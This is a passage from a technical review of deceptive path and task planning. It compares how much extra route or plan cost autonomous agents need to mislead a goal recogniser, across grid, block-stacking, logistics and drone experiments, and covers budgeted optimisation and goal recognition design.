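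In 500 runs with each planner, the package arrived first in 52.8 per cent of cases on ordinary routes, 75.4 per cent with the simulation score and 74 per cent with the entropy score. Deception roughly halved the number of lost packages, which made the extra distance worthwhile here. The pirate still won about a quarter of the races, even though its observer was badly misled. Even when the observer's accuracy is low over the whole journey, the pirate may be close to the right goal by luck or receive the right prediction in time.

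The same planner required more resources when Nichols and colleagues simulated a delivery drone flying at 90 metres per second, with a turning radius of 300 metres, over a map 10 kilometres across.

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary routes | Accuracy on deceptive routes | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle, simulation score | 46% | 10% | up to 16% |
| Drone, simulation score | 47% | 19% | 29% |
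| Drone, entropy score | 47% | 27% | 22% |

Deception lengthened the drone's path more than the small vehicle's and was less effective. The layout of the goals and obstacles is a more likely cause than the drone's turning circle, which was smaller relative to the map than the small vehicle's, but the experiment did not separate the two. Changing the map and vehicle once took the extra length well outside the range of 15 to 20 per cent, so that range is better read as a result for particular maps than as typical.

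### Newer planners

In several later planners, the extra path length is a setting, so it is a poor measure of what deception requires. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained an agent on six small grid problems and then tested it in a simulated forest it had not seen. They adjusted how deceptive it was by allowing it 15, 20, 25 or 30 extra steps, and with more steps it swung farther towards the decoy. The experiment shows what an agent can do with a given number of extra steps, but not how few it needs to deceive.

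Fang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with two agents that shared an energy budget. They set aside 450 of 1,500 units for movement that does not serve the real goals. If direct travel used all of the remaining 1,050 units, deception could increase the team's energy use by up to 43 per cent. They chose this limit in advance, and their planner still assumes a passive observer who expects the agents to take an optimal path.

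In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the length of each route with that of the shortest possible route. They used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with five possible goals and large obstacles. Their observer was a neural network that learned from each completed journey, over 400 journeys in a row. An older planner that kept to largely the same route deceived this network well at first, but less and less as the journeys went on. The new planner kept changing its routes and continued to deceive the network, but it took "slightly longer paths", which Cao and colleagues attribute to its continual exploration.

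## Is deception as cheap outside navigation?

A robot that stacks blocks or a firm that delivers parcels may also want to hide its goal. Both tasks involve more than a route on a map, but an observer can still watch and interpret the actions in the plan. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) measured how much it costs to make such plans misleading. Their lowest-cost useful strategies added 17 to 30 per cent to the cost of a plan. The resulting plans misled a recogniser well on a grid, a little in parcel delivery and no better than an ordinary plan in block stacking.

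The experiment used three kinds of problem. In grid navigation, an agent moves between neighbouring squares and sometimes has to fetch a key to open a locked one. In block stacking, a robot hand rearranges lettered blocks until they spell a word. In logistics, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between locations. Price and colleagues made ten problems of increasing difficulty for each kind, each with a real goal and two decoys.

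For problems like these, a planner works with states instead of places. A state is a full description of the situation, such as which block is on top of which, and each action turns one state into another. The planner can still compute the optimal cost from any state to any goal.

### Deceptive plans without a map

In navigation, a planner can send the agent through the tipping point. Price and colleagues chose landmarks, centroids and minimum covering states as intermediate targets because they exist in any planning problem.

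A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal. If a goal lies behind a red lock, having the red key is a landmark for it. Goals often share landmarks, so an agent that achieves the shared ones first gives little away. The paper has four strategies of this kind:

- The agent completes the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal, and then turns to the real goal.
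- The agent achieves only the landmarks that the two goals share, and then the rest of the real goal's landmarks.
- After the shared landmarks, the agent also achieves those that only the decoy needs, and then those that only the real goal needs.
- The agent achieves the real goal's landmarks in order of how many of the possible goals need them.

A centroid is a state with the lowest average cost to the possible goals. A minimum covering state is one with the lowest maximum cost to any of them. In one of the paper's grids, a centroid lies 1, 3 and 5 moves from the three goals, while a minimum covering state lies 3 moves from each. The agent follows an optimal plan to the chosen state, then another from there to the real goal. If the planner uses all the goals to calculate that state, the first part of the plan is the same whichever goal is real.

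Price and colleagues also calculated these states using only the decoys, which draws the agent towards them, and using only the real goal and the decoy nearest the start. Other versions use states far from the goals instead of close to them. In total, they compared twelve new strategies with a baseline from path planning, in which the agent first heads for the decoy closest to the real goal.

### Counting deceptive actions

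Price and colleagues define deception differently from Masters and Sardina. They call an action deceptive if no optimal plan from the agent's current state to the real goal could begin with it. Such an action takes the agent off course, whatever the observer believes afterwards. Their three measures are:

*deceptive quantity = off-course actions / all actions in the plan*

*deception cost = (cost of the plan − optimal cost) / cost of the plan*

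*deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost*

An optimal plan has a deception cost of zero. For any other plan, deception cost is lower than extra cost, because deception cost is a share of the whole plan's cost and extra cost is a share of the optimal cost. A deception cost of *D* corresponds to an extra cost of *D* / (1 − *D*). For example, if deception accounts for half of a plan's cost, the plan costs twice as much as the optimal one, and the extra cost is 100 per cent.

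The paper's main example is a grid with coloured keys and locks, where every action costs 1 and the optimal plan takes 24 actions. The four landmark strategies produce these plans:

| Strategy | Actions | Extra cost | Off-course actions | Deceptive quantity | Deception cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the decoy first | 48 | 100% | 14 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Shared keys first | 30 | 25% | 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
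| Shared keys, then the decoy's | 36 | 50% | 7 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Most widely needed keys first | 34 | 42% | 6 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

When every action costs 1, the length of the plan cancels out, and the score is the number of off-course actions divided by the number of extra actions. The 30-action plan scores 4/6 (0.67) and the 48-action plan 14/24 (0.58). The shorter plan scores higher because it uses fewer extra actions for each off-course action, although it has far fewer off-course actions. The score therefore measures efficiency rather than the amount of deception, so a plan can score high while hardly deceiving anyone.

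The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs to recover from an off-course one. On an open grid, a step away from the goal adds two moves to the plan, the step itself and another to make up the lost ground, so every plan that is longer than optimal scores exactly 0.5. In logistics, loading a package that has nothing to do with the real goal adds only one action, because nobody has to unload it, which gives a score of 1. The averages in the experiment fit this. The best strategy scored 0.50 on the grid, 0.52 in block stacking, where a wrongly placed block usually has to be moved again, and 0.85 in logistics.

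### Results in the three kinds of problem

Price and colleagues also tested the plans on two recognisers that update their estimate after every action: Mirroring, which is based on how people recognise goals, and a version of Mirroring that adds landmarks. The failure rate is the share of the plan during which the recogniser did not rank the real goal first. The table compares the optimal plan in each domain with the lowest-cost strategy of interest and the decoy-first baseline. The last column is only approximate because it multiplies the average plan length by the share of the plan during which the landmark recogniser ranked the real goal first.

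| Problem and plan | Average cost | Extra cost | Failure rate, Mirroring | Failure rate, with landmarks | Actions that reveal the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid:** optimal | 6.8 | – | 0.72 | 0.31 | 4.7 |
| Minimum covering state, nearest decoy | 8.2 | 21% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Decoy first | 14.0 | 106% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| **Blocks:** optimal | 8.0 | – | 0.54 | 0.33 | 5.4 |
| Centroid, nearest decoy | 10.4 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 7.1 |
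| Decoy first | 17.7 | 121% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| **Logistics:** optimal | 13.7 | – | 0.44 | 0.40 | 8.2 |
| Minimum covering state, nearest decoy | 16.0 | 17% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 7.4 |
| Decoy first | 21.3 | 55% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.9 |

On the grid, the lower-cost strategy achieved most of what the decoy-first plan did for about a fifth of the extra cost. Both had about the same number of actions that revealed the goal, because the decoy-first plan had a lower share of them but was longer. This agrees with the navigation experiments of 2017, in which the lowest-cost fully deceptive routes added 15 per cent to the path cost and routes through a decoy added 74 per cent.

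In block stacking, the low-cost strategy left the landmark recogniser's failure rate unchanged, so the longer plan only gave the observer more revealing actions to watch. It raised the failure rate of plain Mirroring slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. A centroid calculated without the real goal did better overall, with failure rates of 0.60 for Mirroring and 0.57 for the landmark recogniser, but it added 58 per cent to the plan cost. Only the three strategies that first completed a decoy or achieved its landmarks raised both rates above 0.6, and their plans cost more than twice the optimum.

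Logistics lies between the two. An extra cost of 17 per cent raised the landmark recogniser's failure rate from 0.40 to 0.54, still below the 0.67 expected from guessing among three goals. But the decoy-first plan had a much lower cost than in the other domains, and both recognisers missed the real goal for about nine tenths of the plan.

### Why the kind of problem matters

An open grid has many optimal plans, so a planner can often stay close to a decoy without taking a longer path. Price and colleagues note that logistics problems typically have fewer optimal plans, which gives a planner fewer ways to do this. In block stacking, the natural halfway state has most of the blocks on the table, and an honest agent often passes through a similar state when it takes the old towers apart. Going there on purpose probably doesn't mislead the observer, which would explain why the centroid strategy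 failed.

A decoy-first plan probably takes more extra work with blocks than with packages because the agent has to undo more of what it did for the decoy. A block can only be in one place, so an agent that has built the wrong word must take at least part of it apart. A package delivered as a decoy can often stay where it is, and a truck that has driven to an airport for one package may be able to collect another there. The extra work that deception takes outside navigation thus depends partly on whether the goals conflict.

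The grid result may owe even more to deception that adds no moves than its 21 per cent extra cost suggests. Under the 2023 definition, a plan of optimal length scores zero, while a longer one on these grids should score at least 0.5, since an agent can make up for a wrong move with one further move. The cheap strategy averaged 0.10 over ten problems, so at most two of its plans can have been longer than optimal. Two problems out of ten could raise the average failure rate by no more than 0.2, but it rose by 0.44. Most of the improvement would then have come from plans that were as short as the optimal plan used for comparison but took a different route. This inference rests on rounded averages, and it implies a deceptive quantity somewhat higher than the published 0.06.

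With ten problems per domain and no published spread for the costs or failure rates, one or two unusual problems could account for much of any difference. The plans were also short. On a grid where the optimal plan averages 6.8 actions, one step in the wrong direction and one step back add 29 per cent. Picking the best of twelve strategies after seeing the results also favours a lucky one. In logistics, four other strategies added between 11 and 18 per cent to the plan cost but left the landmark recogniser's failure rate between 0.34 and 0.44, about the same as for the optimal plan. The evidence that low-cost plans fail to deceive in block stacking is more convincing, because none of the seven strategies that added less than 80 per cent to the plan cost raised the landmark recogniser's failure rate above 0.57.

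Plans that add few actions can also take longer to compute. In logistics, the minimum covering strategy took an average of 66 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the decoy-first plan and 0.6 for the optimal one. Price and colleagues still recommend centroids and minimum covering states for very long plans, where following a decoy could add hundreds of actions.

### Is ambiguity deception?

Whether a plan can deceive at no extra cost depends on what counts as deception. Under the 2023 definition, every action in an optimal plan is truthful, so a plan with any deceptive action costs more than the optimum. Masters and Sardina's 2017 definition allows an optimal plan to be deceptive, because a tie between the real goal and a decoy is enough. Masters co-authored both papers.

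The argument for the stricter definition starts from the ordinary meaning of "deceive", which philosophers broadly agree is to foster or maintain a false belief. An observer who thinks the real goal is one of three possibilities is uncertain, but what she believes is true. Price and colleagues therefore call an ambiguous plan confusing, not deceptive. Their definition also has a practical advantage, since it doesn't refer to a recogniser and gives the same result whoever is watching.

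The case for including ambiguity is that the observer usually has to act on what she believes. An assassin who cannot tell which of five buildings a convoy is heading for is little better off than one who has picked the wrong building. Ambiguity can also work against an observer who understands the method. If she knows that the agent always feints towards a decoy, she can discount the feint, but knowing that an agent keeps several goals equally plausible does not tell her which one is real.

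The open grid from the earlier sections shows how much the result depends on the definition. The agent starts at (0,0), the real goal is at (6,8), and the decoy is at (−6,8). On the two longer routes, the agent first moves left.

| Route | Moves | Extra cost | Deceptive, 2017 definition | Decoy strictly ahead | Deceptive, 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up the middle, then right | 14 | 0% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
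| One column to the left, up, then right | 16 | 14% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Through the decoy | 26 | 86% | 20 | 19 | 6 |

More than half of the free route is deceptive under the 2017 definition, but none of it is under the 2023 definition. Even the route through the decoy is deceptive for only 6 of its 26 moves under the 2023 definition. Each off-course move on this grid adds two moves to the plan, so a plan with a quarter of its moves off course must be twice as long as the optimal one, and no plan can have half its moves off course. The 2023 definition itself therefore makes deception seem to require much longer plans.

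The middle row shows a weakness in the argument for the 2023 definition. The objection to ambiguity is a good reason to leave out ties, but the recogniser ranks the decoy strictly first after nine of the sixteen moves on this route. The observer has a false belief during those moves, as the philosophers' definition requires, yet the 2023 definition counts only the first move to the left as deceptive. It can also make the opposite mistake, because a step down from (2,4) to (2,3) is off course and therefore deceptive by the 2023 definition, although the recogniser still ranks the real goal first.

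Counting the steps on which a decoy is strictly ahead would exclude ambiguity without these problems, though the result would still depend on the recogniser. By this count, a route on this grid that misleads for more than half its length is 14 per cent longer than an optimal one. The 2023 measures are more useful for describing how much effort a plan wastes. The experiment shows that a plan can leave the real goal unclear without wasting effort, because the optimal plans on the grid have a deceptive quantity of zero, yet Mirroring failed to rank the real goal first for 72 per cent of their length.

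### What ambiguity costs in other planning problems

If ambiguity counts as deception, an agent outside navigation can also hide its goal without raising the cost of its plan. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a port that has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. The observer knows the port's initial stock, and her informants tell her when something is loaded or delivered but not which crate it was. She can work out which crate was loaded from the initial stock if the port loads it before the new cargo arrives, but not if the port loads it afterwards. The two plans contain the same actions in a different order, so they cost the same.

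In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas had earlier proposed that an agent could hide its goal by following paths that might lead to several goals. Their method hides only the part of the plan that the goals have in common. Kulkarni and colleagues set a stricter standard. In what they call a *k*-ambiguous plan, everything the observer has seen by the end of the plan must still fit at least *k* of the possible goals.

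To produce such a plan, their planner picks a set of *k* goals that includes the real one, chooses one of them at random and finds a sequence of observations that fits all *k*. It then looks for a plan that produces the same observations but ends at the real goal. Because the planner starts from a random member of the set, an observer who runs the same program learns nothing more. If all the goals are equally likely initially, even an observer with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/*k* chance of identifying the real one. None of the strategies in the 2023 experiment has this kind of guarantee.

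In the 2019 experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the cost of this guarantee on 50 randomly generated problems in each of three domains: block stacking, logistics, and Driverlog, in which drivers walk to trucks and use them for deliveries. There were five possible goals, and the plan had to keep at least three of them open. The observer saw the type of each action, such as "stack" or "load truck", but not the objects involved. For comparison, the researchers also computed legible plans, which are meant to help a friendly observer by narrowing the possible goals to at most two.

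| Domain | Optimal plan | Ambiguous plan | Extra cost | Legible plan | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 9.6 | 12.33 | 28% | 12.4 | 29% |
| Logistics | 23.74 | 28.63 | 21% | 27.25 | 15% |
| Driverlog | 11.16 | 14.33 | 28% | 13.5 | 21% |

Ambiguous plans were 21 to 28 per cent longer than optimal, a much smaller increase than for the decoy-first plans of 2023. But the legible plans were also longer than optimal, and in block stacking they were slightly longer than the ambiguous ones, so some of the extra length has nothing to do with secrecy. It may come from the search method, which looks for a plan that meets the requirement, not the shortest one. Shorter ambiguous plans could therefore exist. However, the averages exclude the 25 of 150 problems on which the planner ran out of time, and these may have been the harder ones.

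Hiding the goal can lengthen an individual plan far more than it does on average. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes a problem with four blocks in which the optimal plan takes 6 actions and the ambiguous plan takes 12. Both plans start with the same six actions, which achieve the real goal. In the ambiguous plan, the agent then uses six more actions to pick up blocks and put them down again, so that the observer's record also fits the decoy goals. Kulkarni and colleagues call such additions "time-wasting" actions.

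The observers in these experiments also had poorer information than those in the 2023 study. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, point out that standard goal recognisers are designed for observations that each correspond to a single action or state. When several actions look the same, one series of observations can fit a valid plan for every goal the agent wants to keep open, and such a recogniser can no longer rank the goals accurately. The observer's poor sensors therefore help hide the goal without extra effort from the agent. An observer who could see which block the hand was holding would rule out many of those plans, so the figures of 21 to 28 per cent don't apply to the fully visible actions that Price and colleagues tested.

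## How does a planner find the most deceptive route within a fixed budget?

A convoy that has fuel for 25 kilometres and a destination 20 kilometres away can spend 5 kilometres on misleading its observer. The strategies of 2017 set out how long the deception should last and accepted whatever distance that took. With a budget, the user sets the distance, and the planner looks for the most deception it can get for it. If every move has a known cost and *R* is the budget, the problem is:

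*find the route from the start to the real goal with the highest total deception and a total cost of at most R*

Random travel times need other methods, usually based on linear programming.

### A fixed score for every place

To add up deception along a route, a planner needs a score for each part of it. The short cost-difference formula ranks the goals using only the agent's current place, so each place can have a fixed deception score, whatever route led there. The planner can calculate all the scores before the journey, multiply each by the length of the move that leads to the place, and add up the results. This would not work against the neural observer of Nichols and colleagues, because its output at each point depends on the whole route so far.

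The budget also rules out much of the map. A place can be on the route only if its distance from the start plus its distance to the real goal is at most *R*. On the open grid from the earlier sections, with the start at (0,0) and the real goal at (6,8), a budget of 14 moves leaves 63 usable squares and a budget of 16 leaves 95.

### Why a budget makes the search hard

An ordinary route-finder keeps only the shortest route it has found to each place. This is safe because the shortest route across a bridge always includes the shortest route to the bridge. It no longer works when the planner wants the most deceptive route within a distance budget. Suppose one way to the bridge takes 5 kilometres and scores 2 points for deception, while another takes 8 kilometres and scores 6. The longer way is better if the whole journey still fits the budget, but whether it fits depends on the rest of the route,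 so the planner has to keep both. If 20 stretches of road in a row each have a plain branch and a deceptive one, there are more than a million combinations.

Finding the most deceptive route within a fixed budget is a form of the resource-constrained shortest path problem, which involves finding the best route by one measure while keeping another within a limit, such as the cheapest route that takes at most three hours. Choosing among the branches is equivalent to the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

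Whole-number distances make the search much easier. If two partial routes reach the same place after the same distance, the planner can drop the less deceptive one. On the example grid with a budget of 16, it never has to keep more than 95 × 17 = 1,615 partial routes. But this works only if the agent earns a place's score on every visit. If each score counts only once, the planner must also track which scores each partial route has already collected, and the number of partial routes can again become enormous.

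### The model of Xu and colleagues

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, wrote the task as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each connection on the map has one variable per direction, which is 1 if the agent uses the connection and 0 if it doesn't. A standard solver then looks for the values that maximise

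*the sum, over all connections used, of length × (1 + deception score of the place the connection leads to)*

under these conditions:

- The agent leaves the start once more than it enters it, and enters the real goal once more than it leaves it.
- It enters every other place as often as it leaves it.
- The connections it uses have a total length of at most *R*.

The first two conditions are called flow balance, and they make the chosen connections join up into a journey.

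Xu and colleagues tried three scores. The simulation and dissimulation scores are the 2017 measures for a single step. (The paper omits the minus sign from the entropy formula for dissimulation, presumably by mistake, since the score would then rise with certainty.) The combination score is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights in the experiments. These scores take account of every possible goal, while the 2017 strategies use only the real goal and one decoy.

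### An objective that rewards distance

The "1 +" in the objective has a large effect. Take three routes within the budget:

- A 10-kilometre route with a simulation score of 0.5 throughout has a total of 10 × 1.5 = 15.
- A 16-kilometre route with a score of 0 has a total of 16.
- A 20-kilometre route with a score of −0.2, on which the recogniser ranks the real goal first all the way, also has a total of 16.

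The shortest route is the most deceptive of the three, but it has the lowest total. A simulation score can't fall below −1, so extra distance never lowers the total and nearly always raises it. The planner therefore tends to use up the budget. If 2 kilometres remain, it can send the agent out and back along a 1-kilometre side road. Even if both ends have a score of −0.4, the trip adds 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 to the total.

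Without the 1, the planner would still reward deceptive distance but not truthful distance. In the example grid, which shows the effect of a larger budget, the planner maximises the number of moves after which the decoy ranks strictly first.

| Budget | Extra cost | Moves with decoy ahead | Share of route | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| 16 | 14% | 9 | 56% | 7 |
| 18 | 29% | 11 | 61% | 7 |
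| 20 | 43% | 13 | 65% | 7 |
| 26 | 86% | 19 | 73% | 7 |

The first two extra moves shift the whole upward leg one column to the left. After that, each further pair of moves adds only two to the count, whether the agent uses them to go farther left or to step back and forth on the decoy's side. However large the budget, the agent still needs one move to the middle line and six more to the real goal. A planner that maximises total deception is therefore better suited to keeping the observer misled for a long time than to getting the agent as close as possible to its goal before the observer finds out.

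The objective also depends on the recogniser's probabilities, which the short formula estimates poorly. When β, the recogniser's efficiency setting, is 1, an agent standing on the decoy at (−6,8) has a simulation score of only 0.06. The score is 0.995 at (−6,0), which is 8 moves short of the decoy and farther from the real goal than the start is. The entropy score has a similar weakness, since it is almost as high at (3,8), just three moves from the real goal, as it is for an exact tie. These scores strongly reward a planner for wandering near the start and give it little reward for hiding its goal later.

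Flow balance also allows a loop that the agent never travels. In a loop around a city block far from the route, every corner has one connection in and one out, so the loop satisfies the conditions and adds to the total. Xu and colleagues give a procedure for ordering the chosen connections when a route contains loops, but it assumes that every loop touches the route, which the published conditions do not guarantee. A practical version would need an extra rule against detached loops, like the rules that planners of delivery rounds use.

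### The comparison at a budget of 13.07

Xu and colleagues compared their routes with the shortest route and the four 2017 strategies on an 11 by 11 grid with diagonal moves. They set the budget at 13.07, the length of the three 2017 routes that go through the tipping point. In the table, "yes" means the route was deceptive at that checkpoint on the way to the last deceptive point. The extra lengths are calculated from the published route lengths.

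| Route | Cost | Extra cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest (A*) | 8.24 | – | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Via the decoy | 15.66 | 90% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct to the tipping point | 13.07 | 59% | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Direct, with biased search | 13.07 | 59% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truthful places pruned | 13.07 | 59% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
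| Budget, simulation score | 13.07 | 59% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Budget, dissimulation score | 11.07 | 34% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Budget, combination score | 13.07 | 59% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At this budget, the simulation and combination routes did no better at the checkpoints than the 2017 pruned route, which had the same path cost. The pruned route took 66 milliseconds to compute, the combination route 145 and the simulation route 850. The checkpoints give only yes-or-no results, so they don't measure whether the new routes put the decoy farther ahead.

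The dissimulation route looped near the start and then lost its deceptiveness in the last two fifths of its length. This fits a weakness of the entropy score, which is highest at the start, where all the goals are equally likely, and hardly falls when the agent later reveals its goal.

This route left 2 units of its budget unused, which is odd. Under the published objective, each extra unit of distance should add at least 1 to the total, because entropy is never negative. A step to a free neighbouring square and back would have used exactly 2 units. Perhaps the solver stopped before it found the best answer, or it used the 2 units on a detached loop that did not appear in the final route.

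Xu and colleagues drew the routes for each score at several values of the budget *R*, but did not publish a curve of deception against budget. At *R* = 8, the simulation route was visibly less deceptive than at higher budgets. Loops appeared as the budget grew. The combination routes resembled the dissimulation routes at low budgets and the simulation routes at high ones, presumably because making the goals look equally likely takes less distance than making a decoy look most likely.

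A larger test used maps from the public benchmark collection, with two to five possible goals and budgets equal to the cost of the direct 2017 route. For routes planned with the dissimulation score, the recogniser's F-measure, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell from about 0.8 with two goals to below 0.5 with five. Some of that fall is due to chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two goals and a fifth of the time with five. But the dissimulation routes also deceived better than the pruned routes when there were more than three goals, and the combination routes did so in every case. Taking all the decoys into account does seem to help when there are several.

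### Larger maps

The solver's computing time grows very quickly with the size of the map. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by planning on a coarse copy of the map and then refining the result (*Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*).

The program first merges each block of *k* by *k* squares into one square, which counts as passable if at least half of the original squares are. It plans a deceptive route on this smaller map. It also builds a subgoal graph of the full map, which has a point at each protruding corner of an obstacle and a link between any two points with a clear way between them. A shortest path around obstacles turns only at such corners, so the graph can leave out the open space. The program adds the places on the smaller map's route to the graph, plans a deceptive route again on the enlarged graph, and connects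 the points on that new route with ordinary shortest paths.

One of the test maps had 8,895 places and 66,783 connections. Setting *k* to 2 reduced the number of places to 2,350, and setting it to 8 reduced it to 151. The next table gives the results for 50 problems, each with two decoys.

| Score and map | Planning time (seconds) | Deceptive at 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
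| Simulation, full map | 43.1 | 100 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 86 |
| Simulation, *k* = 2 | 9.9 | 96 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| Simulation, *k* = 8 | 7.9 | 98 | 80 | 70 | 66 | 52 |
| Dissimulation, full map | 26.3 | 94 | 76 | 72 | 72 | 56 |
| Dissimulation, *k* = 2 | 8.4 | 92 | 74 | 64 | 60 | 38 |
| Dissimulation, *k* = 8 | 6.0 | 96 | 80 | 66 | 62 | 30 |
| Combination, full map | 35.3 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 98 | 92 |
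| Combination, *k* = 2 | 9.5 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 92 | 82 |
| Combination, *k* = 8 | 5.6 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 82 | 60 |

Halving the map's scale (*k* = 2) made planning with the simulation score more than four times as fast, and the share of deceptive routes fell by at most 6 percentage points at any checkpoint. Going from *k* = 2 to *k* = 8 saved only 2 more seconds, and the share fell by another 28 points at the last checkpoint. A planner that already has the scores therefore has little reason to shrink the map by more than half.

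Xu and colleagues timed the score calculation separately. It took an average of 9,038 seconds (about two and a half hours) on the full map, 1,112 seconds at *k* = 2 and 3 seconds at *k* = 8. The full-map time suggests that their program ran separate searches for each place. A program that used the single sweep from each goal described earlier might not need a coarse map for this part.

Even on the full map, the simulation routes were deceptive in only 86 per cent of cases at the last checkpoint, while the pruned routes of 2017 were deceptive there in 100 per cent of cases on their own set of 50 problems. A planner that maximises total deception can produce a route with a truthful stretch if the route is more deceptive elsewhere. An agent that must never reveal its goal before the tipping point therefore needs a rule against truthful places as well as a budget.

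### What an observer can infer from a known budget

The observer may also know roughly how much time or fuel the agent has to spare. In goal recognition design, she uses this knowledge to change the layout of a place so that the agent's goal becomes clear sooner. The field's main measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal is certain. In the original version, the agent always takes a shortest route. Xu and colleagues recount an example in which such an agent can take four steps without revealing which of two goals it is heading for, and blocking a single move reduces that number to zero.

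Keren, Gal and Karpas extended the measure in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015) to agents with a fixed allowance for detours. The effect of the allowance on a map with two goals follows from the distances used for the radius of maximum probability. Let *a* and *b* be the optimal costs from the start to the two goals, *c* the distance between the goals, and *e* the extra distance that the agent can afford on the way to either. After *n* steps, the agent is *x* from one goal and *y* from the other. Both goals are still possible only if

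*n + x ≤ a + e and n + y ≤ b + e*

Since *x* + *y* is at least *c*, adding the two conditions gives

*n ≤ (a + b − c)/2 + e*

The first term is the highest path completion that any route can have at its last deceptive point. On the example grid it is 8, so an agent with no spare moves can keep its goal uncertain for at most 8 moves, and an agent with 2 spare moves can do so for at most 10. In both cases the last uncertain square is (0,8), which is 6 moves from the real goal, so the spare moves only delay the agent's arrival there.

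Keren, Gal and Karpas also considered a more deceptive agent, which follows an optimal path to a different goal for as long as it can still reach its own within budget. The limit is then (*a* + *b* − *c*)/2 + *e*/2, because each step past the tipping point adds another step on the way back. On the grid, 2 spare moves let the agent follow a shortest route to the decoy for 9 moves instead of 8, and it needs 12 spare moves to reach the decoy itself.

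Obstacles can make the first few spare moves much more useful. If an observer blocks the square (0,4), an agent with no spare moves can keep both goals possible for only 3 moves instead of 8. With 2 spare moves, it can walk round the blocked square and keep both goals possible for 10 moves, the same as without the block. A barrier that works well against agents that take the shortest route may therefore do nothing against an agent with a few spare moves.

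A budget can also limit the number of suboptimal actions instead of the total distance. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, assume that the agent takes at most *m* such actions in a setting where actions have uncertain outcomes. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) points out that all these methods become slow when the observer can change the layout in many ways, because she has to recalculate worst-case distinctiveness for each option. It adds that work on suboptimal agents has mostly dealt with a limited number of deviations.

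### A budget or a weighted sum

Many planners have no hard limit and instead minimise a weighted sum:

*cost of the route − w × total deception*

In a weighted sum of cost and deception, the weight *w* sets how much extra cost the user will accept for one unit of deception. Adversarial RRT* uses such a sum. A weighted sum is fast to optimize because each connection gets a single adjusted cost, and if none of these costs is negative, an ordinary shortest-path search finds the best route.

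If *w* is too high, some deceptive steps have a negative adjusted cost, so each trip round a loop of such steps lowers the sum. On the example grid, where deception is the number of moves with the decoy ahead, a weight below 2/9 gives the 14-move route and a weight between 2/9 and 1 gives the 16-move route. Above 1, circling on the decoy's side keeps lowering the sum, so the search has no best route to return. Nichols and colleagues avoid this by keeping their weight and scores low enough that no metre has a negative cost.

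A weighted sum can also miss good routes altogether. Suppose the convoy has these three options:

| Route | Length | Deceptive distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 km | 0 km |
| B | 23 km | 5 km |
| C | 28 km | 20 km |

If the convoy has fuel for 25 kilometres, B is the best choice. But B has a lower sum than A only if 5*w* is more than 3, which means *w* is above 0.6, and a lower sum than C only if *w* is below one third. No weight meets both conditions, so as the weight rises, the planner switches directly from A, which deceives nobody, to C, which needs more fuel than the convoy has.

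On a graph of deception against cost, B lies below the straight line between A and C, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. This isn't a problem on the open plane, where each extra unit of distance adds less deception than the one before, so every option along the midline is best for some weight. Obstacles can make deception increase in jumps. On the grid with the wide obstacle, the best routes of 16, 18 and 20 moves put the decoy ahead for only 1, 3 and 5 moves, while going round the obstacle takes 22 moves and puts it ahead for 14. A weighted sum would skip the routes of 16, 18 and 20 moves. Those routes are little more than pacing near the start, so an agent with 6 spare moves loses only a little by missing them.

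Even if a weighted sum misses the best route, it can put an upper limit on how deceptive a route within the budget can be. At a weight of 0.4, A and C both have a sum of 20 and B has a sum of 21. No route has a sum below 20, so a route of at most 25 kilometres can be deceptive for at most (25 − 20)/0.4 = 12.5 kilometres. B is deceptive for 5 kilometres, so another route could add at most 7.5. A planner that has found B can use that limit to decide whether a slower exact search is worth running.

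### Replanning every few steps

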